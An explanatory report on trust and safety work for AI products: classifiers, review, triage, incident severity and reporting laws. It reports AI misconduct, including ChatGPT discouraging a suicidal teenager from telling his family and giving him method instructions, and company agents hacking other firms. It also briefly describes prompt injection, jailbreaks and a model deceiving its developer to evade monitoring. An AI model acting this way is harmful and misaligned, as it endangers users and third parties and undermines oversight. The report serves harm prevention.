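# Trust and safety operations for AI products: detecting harmful use, ranking cases, human review and incident response

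## What trust and safety teams do and how AI products change the work

Trust and safety is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harmful use of a company's product. Trust and safety teams write the rules for customers, look for customers who break them, decide what to do in each case and manage emergencies. Internet companies have had such teams since the late 1990s. Companies that sell AI chatbots, image generators and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) now have them too, and have borrowed many methods from social media companies.

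Trust and safety is most similar to information security. Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, in *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook for a Stanford course, separate the two by asking whether anyone broke the system. A hacker who tricks a database into releasing private records makes it do something its engineers never intended, which is a security problem. Someone who sends a cruel message through a social network is using the network as designed. Trust and safety deals with this "technically correct use" of a product to cause harm. Stamos was Facebook's security chief when the company found that Russia's Internet Research Agency had run hundreds of fake accounts and spent about $100,000 on advertisements around the 2016 US election. The Russian operators had opened accounts, formed groups and bought ads much as other customers did, without hacking Facebook.

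That definition is a little narrow for AI products, because a chatbot can harm a user who hasn't asked for anything forbidden. The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) gives a broader definition that covers any harm arising from an online product, to users or others, whether or not anybody misused it.

### The functions and who performs them

Policy staff write the usage policy, the company's published rules on what its product may be used for. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Companies typically also keep a more detailed internal version for the people who apply the rules, and they test the rules before problems occur. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company asks outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health to identify risks. It then gives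 its model, Claude, difficult prompts and checks the answers against the policy. One such exercise, before the 2024 US election, examined when Claude might give outdated voting information, and Anthropic then added a banner directing users to authoritative sources. The same team advises the staff who train Claude about which requests it should decline.

Engineers and data scientists handle most of the detection work. They build classifiers, which are models that score how likely content or behaviour is to fall in a harmful category. They also run hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of fingerprints from known child abuse images. When one of these systems finds something, it flags the content or account for further checking.

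Trained reviewers then read what the systems flagged. According to an older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, they decide borderline cases and check whether the automated systems' decisions were right.

Enforcement is action against content or an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, blocks on sharing a chat, and account limits or termination. Operations analysts keep enforcement running. OpenAI's advertisement for a Dublin job, *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, lists duties that include building the processes for user reports, appeals and human labelling of examples, and working with outside vendors.

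Investigators focus on people and groups more than on single messages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a procedure that begins with a lead from the company's own tools or an outside partner. Investigators establish what the user was doing and how, and identify who is behind it if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, pass what they learned to the people who maintain the classifiers and policies, and sometimes share it with governments or the public. An investigator at OpenAI described the job as catching "the stuff that the other systems have not caught", and listed colleagues who specialise in child safety, scams, terrorism and violence. This investigator worked on covert influence operations, in which people pose as someone else for political effect.

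Incident response covers events in which use or failure of the product causes, or nearly causes, harm serious enough to need a coordinated response. In the Dublin advertisement, the analyst coordinates complex cases across product, legal, compliance, operations and customer-facing staff.

Most trust and safety professionals work in operations, product, law, public policy, engineering and research rather than in content moderation, which means checking users' posts against a platform's rules. Shulruff and Menking (2026) point this out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, an interview study of 47 practitioners. Outsiders often think the whole field is content moderation.

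### What social platforms had built

Moderation is nonetheless the most elaborate part of the inherited practice. Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018), a law review article, gives the fullest early description of it, drawing on interviews with moderators and former Facebook staff and on leaked rulebooks. It mainly covers Facebook, at a time when no major platform published its internal guidelines.

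The process usually began when a user reported something they disliked. On Facebook, the user pressed a report button and chose a reason from a menu, which partly determined the report's priority. Reports of suicide, terrorism or imminent violence were reviewed first, while reports of nudity, harassment and possible hate speech went into slower queues.

Three levels of staff reviewed the reports. Front-line moderators, whom Facebook called Tier 3, did most of the daily reviewing, typically from call centres in countries such as the Philippines, India, Ireland and Mexico, and often for an outsourcing firm. Tier 2 supervisors and specialists handled urgent reports and anything the front line escalated, and rechecked a random sample of front-line decisions. Facebook often gave the same post to several Tier 3 moderators, and if they disagreed, a Tier 2 moderator decided. Tier 1, usually lawyers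 and policy staff at headquarters, handled the rest.

This arrangement depended on rules that moderators who didn't know one another could apply in the same way. Around 2010, Facebook gave new moderators in India a list of rules on sexual images, which ended by telling them to take down anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two, a former Facebook policy manager told Klonick, the team was removing pictures of people kissing with open mouths. The remedies were precise written rules, long training and more moderators. In 2017, after a video of a murder in Cleveland stayed up for more than an hour, Facebook announced that it would add 3,000 moderators, an increase of two-thirds. Moderators worked on an industrial scale, with quotas. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, a research group at the University of Massachusetts, mentions one moderator in the Philippines who had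 to get through 25,000 pictures a day.

By 2023 the large platforms had added automation to the start of this process. The Atlantic Council describes AI models that predict whether a post breaks the rules, and tools that sort the models' alerts and users' reports into one workflow. Platforms had also gained alternatives to deleting a post, such as labeling it or showing it to fewer people. Appeals, which platforms had once offered voluntarily, had become part of the European Union's Digital Services Act.

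### What changes when the product is an AI model

Social media platforms detect much of the harmful content they host because people see it and report it. A chatbot conversation normally has no audience, and a user who is planning harm has no reason to report it. The exception is a chat that the user shares with others, which OpenAI invites any recipient to report (*How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*). Detection in all other chats depends on automated systems, so a kind of harm that nobody has built a detector for can go unnoticed for a long time.

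OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) listed the company's targets as covert influence operations, child exploitation, scams, spam and malicious cyber activity. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the same priorities in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had.

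By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for talk of suicide and self-harm. In an analysis made after August, it used a sample of conversations to estimate that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Every item on the February list concerns someone who uses the product against other people, so the list would also have suited a social network. But when a user becomes delusional in a private chat, that user is the victim, and there may be no wrongdoer to investigate.

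In such cases the product contributes to the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount the case of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who talked with ChatGPT about suicide in the spring of 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and shortly before his death it gave him instructions for a method. On a social network, another user would have written such messages. Because the company's own model wrote these, banning an account would not fix the problem, and the remedy has to include changing the model.

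AI companies have a tool that platforms lacked, because a model can refuse a request or answer it differently. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically stop the reply or add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides Claude's replies. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes warning screens for users who seek sexual material about children, together with a 24-hour suspension. ChatGPT may also end chats that fixate on violence, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. All of these measures can take effect before an employee reads the conversation.

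Privacy complicates the later steps because, unlike moderators of public posts, reviewers of chats may read things users did not choose to make public, such as confessions. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations.

Moderators could judge many posts one at a time, but a reviewer can tell little from a question about someone's working hours without reading the forty messages before it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only across a long conversation, or across several. After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, the company also acknowledged that the model's own safeguards could "degrade" as a conversation went on. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory tested OpenAI's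 next model that October, found it better at recognising mental health problems but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards for long conversations more reliable.

An AI agent may cause harm through its actions even when the text looks ordinary throughout. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection for this and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. It also added protection against prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in material the agent will read, so that an innocent user's agent does the damage. Because single steps are hard to judge alone in such cases, Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to find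 accounts whose conduct looks harmful only in aggregate.

### Flags, thresholds and errors

Most of these systems use a score and a threshold, the score above which the system flags or acts. Suppose a company handles 10,000 chats in a day, and in 25 of them the user is planning violence. A classifier gives every chat a score between 0 and 1. The company sets the threshold at 0.8, and 100 chats score above it. Reviewers read all 100 and find that 20 are harmful. The other 80 users may have been writing thrillers or asking about the news.

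Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the system flags, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Moving the threshold improves one at the expense of the other, as these invented figures show:

| Threshold | Chats flagged | Truly harmful among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 60% |
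| 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 96% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the company misses one dangerous user instead of five, but its staff must read 276 harmless private conversations. Reviewers have much less to read if the threshold is 0.9, but the company then misses ten dangerous users.

Only a better classifier can improve precision or recall without lowering the other. OpenAI released one for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. Technopolis News reports that in early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images and caught the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. In the example, the same improvement would cut the 100 flags to 52, with the same 20 harmful chats among them. Precision would rise to 38%, and recall would stay at 80%.

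The example gives the total of 25, which a real team would not know. The team can count its false alarms because reviewers have read them, but the five chats it missed are among the 9,900 that nobody opened. This makes recall much harder to measure than precision.

### One conversation from flag to closed case

The following case is invented, but its steps come from OpenAI's April 2026 account of how it handles threats of violence.

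A man loses his job at a warehouse and blames his supervisor. Over nine days he asks a chatbot about unfair dismissal, then about how to find out what car somebody drives, then about which entrances of a building usually have cameras. On the ninth day he asks how to tamper with a car's brakes without the driver noticing. The model refuses. A classifier scores the conversation at 0.91, above the threshold of 0.8, and the system flags it.

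The flag puts the chat in a queue, near the top because the category is violence against another person. This is triage, which means deciding which flagged cases staff review first, who reviews them, and which ones nobody reviews.

A trained reviewer opens the case in a secure system that limits what she can see of the user's data. The last message alone could come from a novelist, so she reads back through the nine days and checks any earlier flags on the account. She can dismiss the case as low risk, find a violation (a use of the product that breaks the usage policy), or pass the case to colleagues for closer review. She finds a violation and also escalates the case, meaning she hands it to people in the company with more expertise or authority.

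An investigator now rates the overall risk against structured criteria and consults a mental health specialist. The man has named his supervisor and asked about a method, but he hasn't said when he would act. OpenAI's criteria allow for this, since people rarely tell a chatbot their target, means and timing. The investigator notices that two days earlier he asked when the late shift ends on Fridays, and it is now Thursday. She judges the danger credible and imminent, so the company makes a referral, which means it passes the information to the police. Most cases end without a referral and involve only the company and the user.

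The company also closes the man's account, bans a second one he had opened under another address, and takes steps to stop him from opening a third. A week later he appeals, saying he was working on a crime story. The reviewer handling the appeal finds no trace of a story in the nine days and upholds the ban, and staff close the case. The engineers keep the reviewers' verdict as a labelled example and look into why the classifier reacted only on the ninth day.

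## What counts as an incident and how its severity is set

Staff in the warehouse example were handling a case, meaning one user who is at risk or poses a risk to someone else. The man's question about brakes was also a violation, and the reviewer could record it as one without deciding whether he meant it. If the chatbot had explained the method and the supervisor had crashed, that would have been an incident. If the chatbot had explained it but the police had stopped the man in the car park, that would have been a hazard, a situation that could have led to harm.

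Cases, violations and incidents overlap, but none implies another. A conversation in which someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is a case, though the person has broken no rule. Someone who drafts a spam email commits a violation that will probably never hurt anybody. If a model gives dangerous advice to people who asked an innocent question, the company has an incident without a violation.

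### How a closed case became an incident

One ChatGPT account shows how a case's label can change with later events. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, told the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Reviewers found a violation but saw no credible and imminent planning, and OpenAI banned the user without telling the police. At that point, the case was a policy violation and was closed. Months later the user, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

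The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* classes these events as an AI incident because people died. An AI system wrote the label, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. The reasoning is also open to challenge, because the entry treats the chats as directly connected to the shooting but gives no evidence that the user would have acted differently without them.

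That matters because the OECD's definition requires a causal link, though an indirect one is enough. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, leads to harm. The harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
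- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. Near misses are therefore hazards.

The definition sets no minimum level of harm. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a chatbot that costs a shop twenty euros has caused an AI incident. An incident can also occur before a product is released, for example if a developer infringes copyright while training a model. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious AI incident" for deaths and other grave harm, and "AI disaster" for events that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. They let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, and note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

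Trust and safety teams define "incident" differently because they have to decide whom to call. They would send the case of the shop's twenty euros to customer support, since it needs no coordinated response. But a near miss can be an incident for the company if the harm would have been serious, because the chatbot has the same flaw whether or not the police reach the car park in time.

### Google's three kinds of incident

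Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's trust and safety department, sorts incidents by what has gone wrong. Cybersecurity incidents, such as malware and unauthorised access, threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system and can affect any product.

AI incidents concern a model's output and logic, and they happen either "on" or "via" the product. An incident happens on the product when the model produces something harmful, such as an invented fact or an unsafe answer. It happens via the product when someone uses the model to make something that causes harm elsewhere, such as misinformation created with Google's image generator, Nano Banana.

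In AI-connected cyber incidents, AI scales up a traditional attack or gives the attacker a new way in. Kumakaw's examples are automated phishing, prompt injection and data theft through email tools.

Sorting incidents by type helps decide who fixes them. If a model gives unsafe answers, the people who train it or build its filters have to change it. If a user is making fake news pictures, investigators can ban the account, but that doesn't remove the pictures already on other companies' platforms. Prompt injection needs both security engineers and people who understand how the model follows instructions.

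### How teams grade severity

An event's severity determines who handles it and how fast. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, drawn from more than 30 frameworks and laws, but a team responding to a new alarm needs a shorter list. Suppose an image tool's filter fails and it starts turning ordinary photographs into nude pictures. Kumakaw includes this practice, called nudification, among the emerging risks for Google.

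The team would consider how serious the harm is to each person. A fake nude picture can cause lasting distress, which is worse than receiving spam but not as bad as a physical attack. Likelihood depends on whether the filter fails every time or once in ten thousand attempts. The number of people affected includes everyone in the pictures, most of whom have never used the tool. Speed matters because that number may double while staff discuss the incident. Engineers might repair the filter in an afternoon, but that wouldn't reverse the harm, because they can't recall pictures that users have already saved and sent to friends. If a child appears in one of the pictures, the team should raise the grade regardless of the other factors, because the tool is producing child sexual abuse material.

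Risk depends on both how grave an outcome would be and how likely it is, but a sensible scale lets a very grave outcome set the grade even when it is unlikely. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of 100 deaths the same score as the certain death of one person, because each comes to one expected death. But a team that ignores the 1% chance may face 100 deaths that it could have prevented.

Many technology companies number their grades from P0, the most urgent, downwards. One of Kumakaw's slides reads "P0 incident incoming!", but none of them defines the grade. The following scale is an illustration that follows common practice in software companies, applied to the image tool:

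| Grade | Example | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The tool makes nude pictures of children | The system wakes the person on call at any hour. Executives and lawyers join at once, and the team may switch the tool off before it knows the cause. |
| P1 | The filter fails for most photographs of adults | An incident lead takes over the same day and sends updates every few hours. |
| P2 | The filter fails only with an unusual prompt, and few people have found it | The team that owns the filter repairs it within days, in working hours. |
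| P3 | A company tester finds a weakness that nobody else has used | The repair joins the ordinary list of engineering work. |

The first severity grade is a guess, because two reported pictures may be the only ones or the first of fifty thousand. Hospitals have the same problem. In Western Australia, WA Health's *Severity Assessment Codes* tell staff to report a clinical incident by the end of the workday, or within 48 hours at most, and give them three working days to confirm the rating. An AI company may not have that long. It is usually safer to start with the worst plausible grade and lower it later, because a false alarm only disrupts a few employees' sleep.

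### What companies must report by law

The American state laws cover a much smaller set of events. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
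- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision.

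The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of a trust and safety team's emergencies fall outside SB 53. Nothing in O'Leary's letter suggests that ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge killer with such a weapon, acted on its own or escaped anyone's control, so the shooting would not qualify as a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify, so SB 53 does not require a company to tell anybody when it finds a user about to kill one person.

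The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition and 24-hour rule, but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

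The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly, as any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, even if the model has not escaped or committed a crime.

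Two sets of reporting duties use this definition. The first applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for doing so. The code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The second set, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, applies to high-risk systems, a category that depends on what a system is for.

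| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
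| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The European reporting deadlines work as a rough severity scale, but they don't depend only on how grave the harm is. A company has two days to report a disrupted power grid and ten to report a death, presumably because the authorities can still act to limit the disruption.

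Several reporting deadlines can apply to the same incident. If a developer confirms on Monday 1 February 2027 that its agent, working unsupervised, has attacked several online retailers and caused $2 billion of damage, it must report to New York by Thursday the 4th, to the AI Office by Saturday the 6th and to California by Tuesday the 16th.

The European report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. Act legal points out that evidence may be gone by the time a company notices an incident, so the Commission expects providers to keep records beforehand. The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

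Article 73 is less settled. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In August, Latvia's central bank still listed the Commission's guidance on Article 73 as a draft. "Malfunction" has a broad meaning in the draft. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples include drops in accuracy and periods when a system is unavailable.

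Lawyers also disagree about what the duty on general-purpose models covers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be for the duty to apply. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed even though the Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did cover an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

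In October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those events. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a company in doubt has good reason to file a report, since filing is a small burden and failing to file may lead to a fine.

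### Four hard examples

The definitions disagree most about events that are common in trust and safety work:

| Event | Company team | OECD | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suicidal user | Case | Neither incident nor hazard, unless the chatbot adds to the danger | Not reportable | Reportable if the model contributes to death or serious harm |
| A thousand users receive the same bad medical answer | Incident | Hazard, and an incident once someone comes to harm | Not reportable | Reportable once one person suffers serious harm |
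| Someone posts a jailbreak online, with no known victim | Incident or routine repair, depending on what it unlocks | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable by itself |
| An agent deletes a customer's files | Incident or support request, depending on the loss | Incident | Not reportable | Reportable if the harm to property is serious |

In the case of the suicidal user, the classification depends on the chatbot's replies. If it responds supportively and suggests a crisis line, the user is in danger but the product has not added to it. If it describes a method, as ChatGPT did for Adam Raine, the conversation is a hazard from that moment, and a serious AI incident if the user dies. The company then has to treat it as more than one person's case, because the same model may be giving similar replies to others. The company will rarely be able to prove what caused the death, but under the code,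 a reasonable likelihood that the model contributed is enough to trigger the ten-day deadline.

Suppose the chatbot in the medical example recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller to 50 people an hour, and the team finds out after 20 hours. None of those 1,000 users has done anything wrong, and each conversation looks harmless when read alone. If one user in 50 follows the advice, 20 people have taken too much, and if one in ten of those needs hospital treatment, two are in hospital. Waiting another 12 hours, until morning, to fix the problem would add 600 users and 12 overdoses. These estimates strongly support a high severity grade, though the rates are all guesses and the team may never hear from the two patients.

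The company therefore can't tell whether the case is a hazard or an incident under the OECD's definitions, and may not know that it must report it to the AI Office. The code partly addresses this by committing companies to look for serious incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. In California, even a hundred deaths would seem to fall outside SB 53, because bad medical advice is not among the kinds of conduct it lists.

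A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If a jailbreak posted online only makes the chatbot swear, an engineer can deal with it next week. If it gets the chatbot to give instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the team has a possible P0, the highest severity level, even though no one has been harmed, and every hour gives more people time to copy the prompt. The OECD's definitions also distinguish hazards by severity, with one that could plausibly lead to deaths classed as a "serious AI hazard".

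The reporting laws mostly don't count a jailbreak as an incident if it hasn't caused harm. The only part of the American definition that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who tricks a model. The code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, yet companies report near misses only as background to a serious incident. Regulators may therefore not learn of a jailbreak until somebody has used it to do serious harm.

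When an agent deletes a customer's files, the incident may fall into either of two Google categories. It is an AI incident if the agent misunderstood the customer's request, and an AI-connected cyber incident if a prompt injection caused the deletion. Kumakaw names wrong actions by agents, as in the first case, as an emerging risk. The customer sees the same empty folder in both cases, so the team may have to start work before it knows which category applies.

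The grade depends mainly on whether the harm can be reversed. If the customer has a recent backup, they lose an hour and the company apologises. The OECD would still count this as an incident because its definition covers any harm to property. The EU requires the harm to be serious. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the factors in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems include how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. The loss of a student's only copy of a thesis is permanent, but the thesis might not be significant enough. If the agent had wiped the patient records of a hospital that had no backup, the company might have to meet the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure.

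## How automated systems detect harmful use

Automated systems detect most of the harmful use that companies find in private chats. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the company's tools. Other systems track account behavior or keep notes on what a user said earlier. The methods differ mainly in how much they examine, from a single picture to weeks of conversation.

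### Hash matching and blocklists

Hash matching finds copies of known child abuse images by comparing the fingerprint of each uploaded picture with those in a database. A match is strong evidence, and the comparison takes little enough computation to run on every upload. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 2024, states that the company checked all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services.

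Hash matching misses any image that isn't in the database, including new photographs and newly generated images. OpenAI therefore also ran classifiers from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child protection software, on the same uploads. When a classifier flagged an image, the system removed it until a moderator had reviewed it.

A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material online. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes blocking illegal addresses in Claude's web search. Lists of words work less well because a word like "shoot" appears in conversations about films and football as well as murder.

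### Small trained classifiers

To build a traditional classifier, staff collect thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The classifier is never given the written policy. It can detect a threat worded in a new way if the threat resembles the examples, and it is fast and cheap to run.

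A classifier's weaknesses come from its training examples, so one that has seen few Vietnamese threats will probably miss some. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a new version of its general moderation classifier that scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, which combined precision and recall across all thresholds. The score rose in 98% of the languages tested. In Vietnamese, Chinese and several other languages, the new version did better than the old one had in English.

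Changing a policy takes a lot of work. If a company that banned all gambling advice decides to allow it where betting is legal, its staff must relabel the old examples and retrain the classifier.

### Large models that read the policy

Staff can put a policy into a large language model's instructions and have the model judge a piece of content, a method described in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). They can then change a rule by editing the instructions. An example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) also includes the account's name, country, follower count and recent posts.

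The model can still produce a score. Before it writes a word, a language model calculates a number for every word it could write next. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a system at TikTok that takes the numbers for "yes" (*a*) and "no" (*b*) and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.82, which is just above a threshold of 0.8.

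A model that gives a score of 0.82 may be right less than 82% of the time. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models and found all of them overconfident. Engineers can correct this by dividing *a* and *b* by a constant chosen using labelled examples. The best constants for Hu's models ranged from 2.7 to 9. With a constant of 3, the score of 0.82 falls to 0.62. The correction leaves the order of the cases unchanged, but a team that keeps its threshold at 0.8 will flag fewer of them. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be wrong for the model that replaces it.

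*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a written policy's wording can alter decisions about content that hasn't changed. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that giving a model written rules can't be relied on without further testing and oversight. But Hu found that rewording the instructions preserved a model's tendency to flag too much or too little in 11 of 12 tests. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that tendency in four tests, all involving two small models.

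Past decisions can clarify the rules, as precedents do in court. The system in *Case as Judge* compares new content with old cases and counts each sufficiently similar case as a vote. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two fast models that take written rules as input but return scores, as a classifier does. Showing them the five most similar past decisions generally helped one model, Jev, but had less consistent effects on the other, Laya.

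### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through the policy in writing before it decides. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. In October 2025, the company released two similar models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to use. OpenAI recommends them when a harm is new, when the distinctions are subtle or when there are too few examples to train a classifier.

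OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model applied several policies to the same text. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner model scored 52.2%, the publicly released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored 43.2%. The scores are low partly because an answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 87% of the time would score about 50% if its errors were independent.

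OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes out helps a reviewer see why it flagged something, but may include invented material, such as rules that aren't in the policy.

Reasoning doesn't always improve a model's results. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-v3.1 to find every violation in a text. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 1 when both are perfect. Switching reasoning on lowered the model's F1, averaged across types of violation, from 0.57 to 0.47 and raised its average response time from 10 to 70 seconds. On a different task, applying unfamiliar rules, reasoning raised its score from 0.60 to 0.65.

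### Anthropic's parallel classifiers

Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers, some prompted and others specially trained. It can run several at once on the same conversation, each detecting one type of harm, while the user keeps talking to the main model. If someone asks for an email that tricks parents into paying a fake school fee, only the fraud classifier should react, not the one for weapons. Because the classifiers are separate, engineers can change the threshold for fraud without affecting weapons detection.

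Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and each classifier adds its own false alarms. The company first gave this account in August 2025 and repeated it in February 2026. Neither version includes precision or recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful use the classifiers miss.

### Account behaviour

Some harmful use is easier to see in an account's activity than in its messages. Anthropic compares accounts with typical usage to look for signs such as a sudden spike in activity, and checks its data against outside reports of threats. OpenAI's 2024 report describes automatically recording each account's violations.

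Such signals are good at finding large operations, such as a spammer who generates 5,000 messages overnight. They would probably have missed the warehouse worker, who asked only a few questions over nine days. They can also flag innocent customers, such as a shop that writes all its product descriptions the week before Christmas. A spike in activity is therefore a reason to check what the account is doing, but weak evidence of a violation.

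### Risk that builds up over time

The classifier in the warehouse example did not react until the ninth day, when the user asked about brakes. If it scored each message separately, it could hardly have reacted sooner, because an earlier question about building entrances would be harmless from almost anyone else.

To detect harmful use of AI agents, Anthropic analyses summaries of many interactions together. Suppose an agent opens a social media profile and writes a post praising a politician. A summary of that session alone would not raise concern, but forty similar summaries from one account would suggest a covert influence operation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, presents this method as early research with room to improve.

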